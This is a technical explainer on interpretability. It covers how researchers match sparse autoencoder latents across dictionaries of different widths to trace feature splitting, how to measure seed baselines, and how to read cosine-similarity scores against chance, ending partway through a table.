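# Matching features across sparse autoencoders of different widths to trace splitting

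## What splitting is and what matching has to establish

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to express the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs mainly to work out what language models represent and how they compute, a field called interpretability. At every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Individual numbers in this list rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each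 concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works because only a few concepts are present at a time.

Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a latent, and researchers hope each latent corresponds to one feature, meaning one concept the model represents. How well this works depends partly on the size of the dictionary. When researchers train a second SAE on the same activations with several times as many latents, some latents reappear almost unchanged, while others seem to have broken up into narrower ones, which is called splitting. The larger dictionary also contains latents with no counterpart in the smaller one. Because the two dictionaries come from separate training runs, no latent literally descends from another. Researchers infer splits by comparing the finished dictionaries, and this inference can be wrong.

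### What an SAE computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into $m$ numbers, one for each latent:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

Training sets the matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b^{\text{enc}}$. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, and in some designs small positive values too. A latent is active on an input when its number $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector:

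$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $m$ is the width of the dictionary. When latent $i$ is active, it adds $d_i$, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction.

In its simplest form the training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with total activation and is weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. Without a penalty of this kind, the SAE could reconstruct well by activating hundreds of latents at once, and no one could interpret the result. An SAE can reduce the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of the decoder directions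 at one. The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large, which makes the reconstruction worse.

Later designs avoid that problem. A TopK SAE has no penalty term and instead keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies this limit across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. In all of these designs, the average number of active latents per input, called L0, is small compared with the width.

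Training on any of these objectives favours directions that reconstruct the activations accurately with only a few active at a time. None of the objectives measures whether those directions are also the model's own concepts, which is a hypothesis about language models.

The objective does not fix the width $m$ either, so someone has to choose it before training starts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. Reconstruction error fell at every doubling, from 2.72 at the narrowest width to 1.14 at the widest, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The error therefore gives no reason to treat any dictionary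 in the series as complete.

The computing budget often determines how wide a dictionary is. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model, and used fitted scaling curves to decide how to divide computation between more latents and longer training. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so only roughly 12 million were in use. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out that wide SAEs reach a lower training loss but often do worse on practical tasks. They write that the usual advice is to train several widths and evaluate each one. Following this advice produces several dictionaries for one layer, with no given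 way of relating them.

### The first observations

Bricken and colleagues found splitting while studying base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token in a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, though its pattern was not obvious until the researchers noticed that it tended to fire on a token that encodes six spaces in a row. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

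The digit latent is the best evidence that the finer division was more than an accident of training. Bricken and colleagues compared how strongly each latent raises the probability of each possible next token. The letter and digit latents promoted mostly the same tokens, but the digit latent promoted further digits far less. They believe this is because two adjacent digits would normally have been merged into one token, so a token containing a single digit is unlikely to precede another digit. The distinction helps the language model predict the next token, but a dictionary of 512 latents was too coarse to show it.

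They conjectured from cases like this that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of "true features", many of them tightly clustered. A narrow dictionary would then represent each cluster with one latent that blends its features, and so would usefully summarise the wide one. In their own data, however, latents for mathematical and scientific prose merged as well as split when traced across three widths, and the links between widths did not form a tree.

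The larger experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet produced the same effect with more familiar concepts. A San Francisco latent in the dictionary of 1 million corresponded to two latents at 4 million and eleven finer ones at 34 million. Nearby latents in the widest dictionary included ones for particular places, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. The researchers found these families by looking for decoder directions that were close together, then read the texts on which each latent fired. This makes the families good illustrations, but it doesn't establish how common they are.

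In the same neighbourhood, Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents for earthquakes that splitting cannot account for. The two wider dictionaries held the group, but the narrowest had no counterpart, and its nearest latents seemed unrelated.

They also searched for whole categories of concepts, including the chemical elements. Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. Wider dictionaries covered rarer elements. As a rough rule, a dictionary was more likely than not to contain a concept once the concept's frequency in the text reached about one over the number of latents in use. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

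Leask and colleagues cite the chemical elements as a case where wide dictionaries represent what narrow ones leave out. The finding doesn't establish this on its own, because Templeton and colleagues were looking for latents dedicated to a single element. They note that a concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction through several others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. A wide-dictionary latent for a rare element might therefore carry information the narrow dictionary lost, or it might repackage what two or three broader latents already conveyed. The earthquake latents are better evidence of new information, because the researchers looked for related latents in the narrow dictionary and found none.

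### What can happen to a concept as the width grows

These observations, with a few from later work, give five outcomes for a concept that some dictionary represents.

A latent may *persist* in wider dictionaries. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, for example, one latent from the dictionary of 768 latents and one from the dictionary of 1,536 have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Both latents fire strongly on the same inputs and promote similar next tokens. A latent is persistent if it has a one-to-one partner like this in every wider dictionary compared.

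It may *split*, as base64 did. One narrow-dictionary latent, the parent, is replaced or joined by several wide-dictionary latents, the children, each of which covers part of its inputs. Bussmann and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where the general latent disappears. For example, separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks replace a latent for punctuation marks. The general concept then has no separate latent in the wide dictionary, but the children's decoder directions still contain it, since every comma is a punctuation mark.

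A latent may *first appear* at the greater width. The 1,536-latent GPT-2 dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the 768-latent dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. A latent like this is *novel* if it carries information that the narrow dictionary lacks. There is some evidence that the "make sure" latent does, because on inputs where it is active, the narrow SAE's reconstruction error is 0.589 higher than on other inputs, while the wide SAE's is only 0.293 higher. In practice, researchers often call a latent novel if its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrow dictionary is below some cut-off. This test only approximates the definition, so the two can classify a latent differently.

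A concept may be *joined with another concept* in a single latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can cover them with six latents and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A wide one has room for nine latents, one for each combination, and can use a single "blue square" latent, called a *composed latent*. Suppose the blue and square directions are perpendicular unit vectors and both concepts are present at strength one. Two separate latents then incur an L1 penalty of 2. One unit-length latent pointing midway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41. The loss falls even though the language model may well treat colour and shape as unrelated.

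In a wider dictionary, a general latent may instead lose part of its coverage, which is called *absorption*. Bussmann and colleagues trained a series of small dictionaries on a four-layer model of children's stories. At 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. At 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" because a separate latent fired on that name instead. The general latent still appears to represent female words, so someone skimming its strongest examples could easily miss the gap.

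These outcomes can also occur together. In the 1,000-latent dictionary, the Lily latent is a child by the definition above, because it covers part of what the female-words latent covered in the 300-latent dictionary. It also causes a hole in the general latent in its own dictionary.

### What a match has to establish

To trace splitting, we need evidence that a latent in the wide dictionary is a child of one particular latent in the narrow dictionary, rather than a novel latent or a reconstruction artefact. A reconstruction artefact is a latent that exists because it lowers the training loss, but marks no new or finer concept.

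The answer matters to anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. Bricken and colleagues had an Arabic-script latent that seemed to be an excellent detector, since Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. In a random sample, however, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script latent fired on them instead. A monitor built on the first latent alone would miss these instances. A monitor could use the whole family of latents, but that requires a reliable way to find its members without including unrelated neighbours.

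This also matters for claims about completeness. Many researchers had hoped SAEs would find what Leask and colleagues call a *canonical* set of units: unique, complete and impossible to break down further. If every latent in a wide dictionary were a child of some latent in a narrow one, the narrow dictionary would be a coarse but full inventory, much as the "true features" conjecture suggests. Novel latents would mean that the narrow dictionary lacked some features entirely. Composed latents would mean that the wide dictionary contained units that break down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues argue that both occur and that no single width gives a canonical set. Templeton and colleagues had also found gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, yet in their widest dictionary they found latents for only about 60% of them.

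Standard quality scores for SAEs do little to distinguish these cases. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that an SAE can score well while splitting one of the network's features across several latents. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations. A good score for the whole dictionary is therefore weak evidence about any one link between two latents.

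Finding a similar latent in the narrow dictionary is not enough to establish a link, because every wide-dictionary latent has some nearest neighbour there. A rule that always accepted the nearest would have given the earthquake latents the wrong parent. Shared inputs are stronger evidence, because a child should fire mostly where its parent fires, but composed latents also pass that test. The "blue square" latent is active only on blue things, and in the perpendicular case above it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square". Judged by direction and inputs, it could equally be the child of either, yet it does not represent a finer kind of blue. To separate such cases, researchers need further evidence, such as whether inserting the latent into the narrow SAE improves its reconstruction (a method called stitching), or whether the language model treats the narrower concept differently,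 as it did with digits in base64.

Two SAEs of the same width, trained on the same activations from different random starting points, do not learn identical dictionaries. Some of the latents that seem to appear or vanish between a narrow dictionary and a wide one would therefore have done so even if the width had stayed the same.

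## Choosing the dictionaries and measuring how much they differ by chance

To measure how much two dictionaries differ by chance, researchers train the same SAE twice and change only the random seed, which determines its starting weights. The share of latents that have a match in the second dictionary is the *seed baseline*. If 60% of narrow latents have a match in a wide dictionary, that is a poor result when the seed baseline is 95%, but nearly the best possible when it is 62%.

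The baseline accounts only for differences in the random seed. If the two SAEs also differ in training text or sparsity, the match rate changes too, and the rate alone doesn't show which difference caused the change.

### What to hold fixed

Both SAEs must be trained on activations from the same place in the same language model. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Researchers train SAEs either on that vector or on the output of one component of the layer, such as the MLP (its feed-forward part). This choice can affect how well SAEs trained from different random seeds agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found more agreement on MLP outputs than on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM (a family of small models), but not in Pythia (a family of models built for research).

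The training text can affect which features a dictionary learns more than the seed does. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of text, some of which shared no datasets. Between 26% and 59% of decoder directions matched from one mixture to another. When dictionaries twice as wide differed only in seed, 54.5% of directions matched.

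Training length is hard to equalise across widths because the average latent is active on a fraction of inputs equal to L0 divided by the width. Leask and colleagues trained each of their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens. If L0 stayed near its final value throughout, the average latent was active about 14 million times in the dictionary of 768 latents and about 134,000 times in the dictionary of 98,304. The wide SAE therefore had roughly a hundredth as many examples from which to learn each direction. Training it for longer would compensate, but the two runs would then differ in length.

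By the same arithmetic, the average latent in this series fires on 4.6% of tokens at the narrowest width and 0.045% at the widest, whatever the latents represent. Rarer firing in a wider dictionary is therefore not evidence of splitting.

### Equal penalty, equal L0 and equal k

There are three quantities a researcher can keep constant in order to hold sparsity fixed, and they are not interchangeable.

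Leask and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient, $\lambda = 8 \times 10^{-5}$, at every width. This coefficient sets the penalty per unit of activation. An SAE with more latents can balance reconstruction and sparsity differently under the same coefficient, and in their series L0 rose from 35.2 at width 768 to 43.9 at width 12,288. The same coefficient also has a different meaning in the JumpReLU SAEs discussed below, where the penalty applies to each active latent, however strongly it fires.

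To get equal L0, a researcher has to tune the penalty separately at each width, or train several SAEs per width and pick the ones whose L0s match. This equalizes only the average number of latents used per token. An SAE that uses 10 latents on half of the tokens and 70 on the other half has an L0 of 40, the same as one that uses 40 latents on every token.

Only SAEs in the TopK family can be matched on k. Giving two TopK SAEs the same k makes the number of active latents equal on every input, without any tuning. In BatchTopK SAEs, the same k makes only the average number equal, so matching k is equivalent to matching L0.

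It is unclear whether k should stay fixed as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues hypothesize that a model builds each representation from at most K features. K would then depend on the language model, not the SAE, so their theorems assume that k equals K at every width. In their main experiments, however, they raised k with width, and they tested a fixed k separately. One apparent case of splitting disappeared when they gave the narrower dictionaries the same k as the widest ones, so a careless choice of k can produce apparent splitting.

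None of these controls equalises reconstruction error, which kept falling in the GPT-2 series even where L0 was flat.

### The available width series

The eight SAEs of Leask and colleagues read the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They use the same training text, number of tokens, optimiser settings and penalty.

| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
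| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

L0 varies by only 1.5 among the six dictionaries with 3,072 or more latents, so comparisons among them keep both the penalty and L0 nearly constant. Comparisons that start from 768 or 1,536 latents do not, and most of the detailed examples that Leask and colleagues give come from those two dictionaries.

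For larger models, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides a public collection of more than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Most sites have one or two widths. To let others study splitting, the collection includes more widths for the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model. At these two sites, the widths range from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, doubling at each step, and each site also has an SAE with about 1 million latents. Each width comes at several values of L0, so researchers can choose closely matched pairs.

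Training length varies across this series. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for the narrowest width, 16 billion for the widest and 8 billion for those in between. Leask and colleagues also tested their methods on the two narrowest SAEs at layer 12 of the smaller model. These have similar L0 values (43.4 and 41.5), but the wider SAE trained for twice as long. For efficiency, Lieberum and colleagues also accepted that training runs going at different speeds would not always use the same data in the same order.

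Paulo and Belrose report, from personal communication with the DeepMind interpretability team, that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. If so, no two of them differ only in seed, and the collection cannot be used to measure how much SAEs differ by chance. Comparing two SAEs of the same width but different sparsity would be a poor substitute, because their common starting point may make them agree more than independent runs would. Paulo and Belrose think that the good matches Balagansky and colleagues found between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 probably depend on this shared seed.

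Peng and colleagues' series has the widest range, with nine dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for each of two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so these latents fire on whole texts rather than on individual tokens. The results may not carry over to the residual stream, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next test. All their SAEs are TopK, with k set to 32 for widths up to 4,096, 64 for widths up to 32,768, and 128 for the two widest. They trained each SAE for a million steps, except the widest Gemini SAE, which they trained for two million. Because too many of that SAE's latents never fired, they also quadrupled the weight of the loss term that revives inactive latents. They count a Gemini latent as persistent only if it has a match in this dictionary, which was trained differently from the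 others.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs at only three widths, from 16,384 to 65,536, but used several seeds at each. They covered three layers each of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. This is the most useful of the four series for measuring how the baseline changes with width.

### How often two seeds agree

The published baselines range from 30% to 94%.

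| Source | Model | SAE type | Width | Rule for a match | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | ReLU with L1 | not broken down | nearest decoder direction | 94% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | TopK | 512 | one-to-one, decoder | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | TopK | 4,096 | one-to-one, decoder | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | TopK | 32,768 | one-to-one, decoder | 54.5% |
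| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK | 16,384 | nearest decoder direction | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK | 32,768 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK | 131,072 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |

Paulo and Belrose applied the strictest rule. They took two SAEs trained on the same data in the same order and computed the cosine similarity between every latent of the first and every latent of the second. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

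They then trained the Pythia SAE with seven more seeds. About 35% of the latents in any one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one of them, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The fraction that did is the latent's reappearance rate. The average rate was about 0.75, which is the seed baseline one would expect from comparing a single pair of dictionaries. About half of the latents were what they call stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer.

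### Why the baselines disagree

All of these comparisons used a threshold of 0.7, so the threshold does not explain the gap between 30% and 94%. Changing it would affect the results, since a stricter threshold lowers agreement for every SAE type that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. Leask and colleagues lowered their threshold to 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so the 94% they measured at 0.7 on GPT-2 does not predict the agreement there.

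The one-to-one rule also explains little. A nearest-neighbour rule can match several latents to the same partner, which could inflate the count, but Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same shared fraction with it, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules selected almost identical sets of latents. Also requiring the encoders to agree can only lower the shared fraction. This may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose found 42% at a width where Peng and colleagues found 54.5%, though the two studies also used different models and data.

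Architecture has a much larger effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types at 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2, with roughly 60 latents active per token. In the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable, compared with 62% and 3% for JumpReLU and 52% and 10% for TopK. However, the L1 SAE reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance against 89% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found higher agreement with L1 training. They attribute the overlap of more than 90% in earlier work on GPT-2 to L1 training and smaller dictionaries. That work includes *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), where training runs were robust to a change of seed even though the seed determined both the text samples and the starting weights.

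Dictionaries also agree less when more latents are active. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. They also varied training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%.

The evidence on width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents. Peng and colleagues found a steep drop between 4,096 and 32,768 latents, but they also doubled k over that interval. In the width series of Gerasimov and colleagues, where k appears to stay constant, the direction of the change depends on the layer. Between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, the share of stable latents rose from 34% to 39% at layer 4 of GPT-2, barely changed at layer 7 and fell from 48% to 43% at layer 10. At layer 7 of the Pythia model, the share of unstable latents rose from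 6% to 47%. A baseline measured at one width is therefore unreliable at another, even in the same model.

### What the unmatched latents are

A latent without a match in a second seed can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each latent, then tested how well it predicted where the latent fired. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters embedded in longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. If this latent had appeared in a wide dictionary with no counterpart in a narrow one, it would have looked clearly novel, even though changing the seed was enough to remove it.

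Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for at least some of these cases. Individual unstable latents rarely recur, but the unstable latents from one run collectively span nearly the same region of activation space as those from another. Each run seems to divide that region differently. To test whether this could produce the effect, they built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself reasonably well. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this shows the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

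An unmatched latent in a wide dictionary may therefore represent information that the narrow dictionary already captured but divided differently among its latents. Unstable latents have some recognisable traits. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them does little damage to the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. They also tend to respond to letter sequences within words. The term "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. An apparently novel latent for words containing "br" thus deserves more suspicion than one for a grammatical construction.

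A good explanation is not enough to remove that suspicion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Stable latents nearly disappeared over a wide range of thresholds, but many latents still received high-scoring explanations.

### Changing only the sparsity

Peng and colleagues ran both controls needed for a width series. They retrained three Gemini dictionaries with new seeds, and three dictionaries for each embedding model with k raised to 128. They compared each retrained dictionary with the original of the same width and counted how many of the retrained dictionary's latents were persistent, meaning they had a match in every wider dictionary.

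| Dictionary (original k) | Matched, new seed | Matched, k = 128 | Persistent, original | Persistent, new seed | Persistent, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 512 (32) | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% | 57.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 4,096 (32) | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 32,768 (64) | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 48.8% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron 512 (32) | – | 80.1% | 50.6% | – | 41.0% |
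| Nemotron 4,096 (32) | – | 80.2% | 69.4% | – | 63.6% |
| Nemotron 32,768 (64) | – | 55.5% | 38.9% | – | 41.5% |

When k changes but width does not, between 50% and 80% of directions still match. In the two narrower Gemini dictionaries, the match rate is about 15 percentage points below the seed baseline. At 32,768 latents the gap is only 4 points, partly because k only doubles there and partly because changing the seed alone already leaves almost half of the directions unmatched.

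Persistence fell in five of the six cases. Peng and colleagues take this as support for the common advice to raise k along with width, but the support is weaker than it looks because they changed k only in the narrow dictionary. The 512-latent dictionary with k at 128 was therefore compared with several wider ones with k at 32 or 64. The change gave the narrow dictionary the same k as all the wider ones only at 32,768 latents. There, persistence fell by 9 points for Gemini and rose by nearly 3 for Nemotron, so the fairest test of equal k is inconclusive.

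Changing the seed, by contrast, hardly altered the persistence rates. At 32,768 latents, the rates for the two seeds were 48.5% and 48.8%, even though only 54.5% of the directions matched between them. A reproducible overall rate therefore doesn't imply that any particular latent is reproducible.

### Reading a match rate against the baseline

To trace splitting, a researcher should start with dictionaries that share a model, site, architecture and training text, and report the number of training tokens, the penalty or k, and the resulting L0 for each. The researcher should then train or find a second narrow SAE with a different seed and match it to the first, using the same threshold and pairing rule as in the comparison between widths. If the SAEs of different widths were trained on data in different orders, the two narrow SAEs should be as well.

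In the Gemini figures, comparing persistence rates with seed baselines changes which dictionary appears to hold up worst. The dictionary of 32,768 latents has the lowest persistence rate, 48.5%, but this is only 6 points below its seed baseline of 54.5%, the rate a second run at the same width achieves. The dictionary of 512 latents has a higher persistence rate, 59.2%, but falls almost 33 points short of its baseline. Chance could therefore explain most of the loss at 32,768 latents, but not at 512. The comparison is rough, because a persistent latent needed a match in eight wider dictionaries at 512 latents and in only two at 32,768, while each baseline comes from a single pair.

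Claims about novel latents also require a second seed of the wide SAE. If a latent is missing from the second wide dictionary, its absence from the narrow one can't be attributed to width. A latent that appears in both wide dictionaries and in neither narrow one is a much better candidate for a novel latent.

One extra seed is enough to estimate a rough match rate, but it shows only whether each latent has a match in that one run. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, 38% of latents were neither stable nor unstable, so a single result for one of them may be due to chance. Relying on a particular link therefore requires several seeds. If even a second seed would take too much compute, the share of unmatched latents is best treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of changing the width.

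## Comparing latents by decoder direction

Most of the match rates so far rest on a single measurement, the cosine similarity between two decoder directions. Researchers usually start from the same measurement when the dictionaries differ in width. For latent $i$ of the wide dictionary and latent $j$ of the narrow one, with decoder directions $w_i$ and $n_j$, it is

$$\cos(w_i, n_j) = \frac{w_i \cdot n_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|n_j\|}$$

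The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The sign of the result matters because activations are never negative. A latent can therefore push the reconstruction only one way along its direction, and two latents with a cosine of −0.9 largely cancel each other.

### One score per latent

To find the closest relative of a wide-dictionary latent, Leask and colleagues compare it with every latent in the narrow dictionary and keep the highest cosine:

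$$s(i) = \max_j \cos(w_i, n_j)$$

Although cosine similarity is symmetric, taking each latent's maximum gives different results depending on which dictionary is scored. Scoring 1,536 latents against 768 gives 1,536 maximum cosines, and scoring in the other direction gives 768. Suppose a parent in the narrow dictionary has two children in the wide one, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.75 to it. If the parent is the best match for both, scoring from the wide side finds both links. Scoring from the narrow side finds only the first, because the parent can have only one nearest neighbour. But if a narrow latent has vanished from the wide dictionary, scoring from the wide side gives it no score, and it never appears as a nearest neighbour.

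Latents could also be matched by encoder direction, but encoder directions are harder to compare because they depend on which other latents are in the dictionary. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a latent's activation measures how much the SAE uses it on an input, while its decoder direction specifies what it represents. The encoder has to detect that content without reacting to other latents' content. For example, suppose a narrow latent's encoder and decoder directions are both the unit vector $d_1$. The wide dictionary keeps this latent and adds another with unit direction $d_2$, at a cosine of 0.6 to $d_1$. To measure $d_1$ without picking up $d_2$, the first latent's encoder must now point along $d_1 - 0.6\,d_2$, which has a cosine of 0.8 with $d_1$, or an angle of about 37 degrees. Its decoder direction is still $d_1$. Real encoders also have thresholds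 and only partly exclude $d_2$, but added latents shift their directions for the same reason.

Leask and colleagues compare decoder directions instead of activations because the cosine between directions captures a latent's effect on the reconstruction and takes less compute. It requires only the SAE weights, not text or a run of the language model. For the two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries, the comparison takes about 0.9 billion multiplications, which is trivial for a modern processor. The two widest have 4.8 billion pairs of latents, and storing every cosine would take about 19 gigabytes at four bytes each. A researcher can avoid storing them all by working through the matrix in blocks and keeping only the best few matches for each latent.

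### What chance alone produces

Even unrelated directions usually have a nonzero cosine similarity. If we fix one direction and draw another at random in $d$ dimensions, their cosine is one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

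The maximum-cosine score takes the highest of many cosines, so its chance level is well above zero. With 768 random directions, the highest cosine is on average between 0.11 and 0.12, about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. This level rises slowly with the size of the narrow dictionary, reaching about 0.15 with 49,152 directions.

The maximum cosine between a latent and the latents of another dictionary is expected to be above zero even by chance. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, compares SAEs of 16,384 latents with Gemma Scope dictionaries in a space of 3,584 dimensions. It reports a mean maximum cosine of about 0.071, compares this with an expected value of roughly 0, and concludes that there is weak but non-zero alignment. An expected value of 0 is correct for one random pair, but the maximum against a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384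 latents would be about 0.066 by chance alone, and higher for a wider dictionary. There may be no alignment to explain apart from the one or two latents in ten thousand that score above 0.7. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, uses a sounder baseline, the maximum cosine between two random SAEs of the same size.

Even that baseline is probably too low, because it assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and SAE latents concentrate along those directions. Two latents about unrelated things can then have similar directions just because both lie in the same crowded region. In an extreme case, decoder directions might occupy only 100 of the 768 dimensions, spread evenly among them. The standard deviation would then rise to 0.1 and the best of 768 would score about 0.3, a score that would be remarkable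 if all directions were equally likely.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) provides some direct evidence of this effect. It compares cosines between pairs of latents in the same dictionary with cosines between random normal vectors. The distribution for latents is shifted slightly to the right and has slightly heavier tails. These small differences affect a maximum more than an average, because a maximum over thousands of pairs comes from the tail.

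A better chance level is an empirical null, which imitates the uneven spread of the real directions. One way to build it is to measure the covariance of the narrow dictionary's decoder directions, draw the same number of random directions with that covariance, and score each wide latent against them. Repeating the draw shows how high unrelated directions score in this space. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) used covariance-adjusted random directions alongside uniform ones in *Features that Make a Difference* to test how sensitive GPT-2's loss is to changes in its activations. The same construction would work for matching. Match scores could then be read on a scale with this null at the bottom and the seed baseline at the top.

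### A geometric model of a split

Beating chance shows that two directions are related, but a child can be related to its parent and still score low. A simple model shows how low. Let the parent's direction be a unit vector $p$, standing for punctuation in general. Each child (commas, full stops, question marks) shares that component and adds one of its own:

$$c_i = p + a\,r_i$$

The vectors $r_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to $p$ and to each other. The number $a$ sets how strong the specific part is compared with the shared part. Each child has length $\sqrt{1+a^2}$, and its dot product with $p$ is 1. Two siblings also have a dot product of 1, because they overlap only in $p$. Dividing by the lengths gives

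$$\cos(c_i, p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}, \qquad \cos(c_i, c_j) = \frac{1}{1+a^2}$$

| $a$ | Parent and child | Two siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
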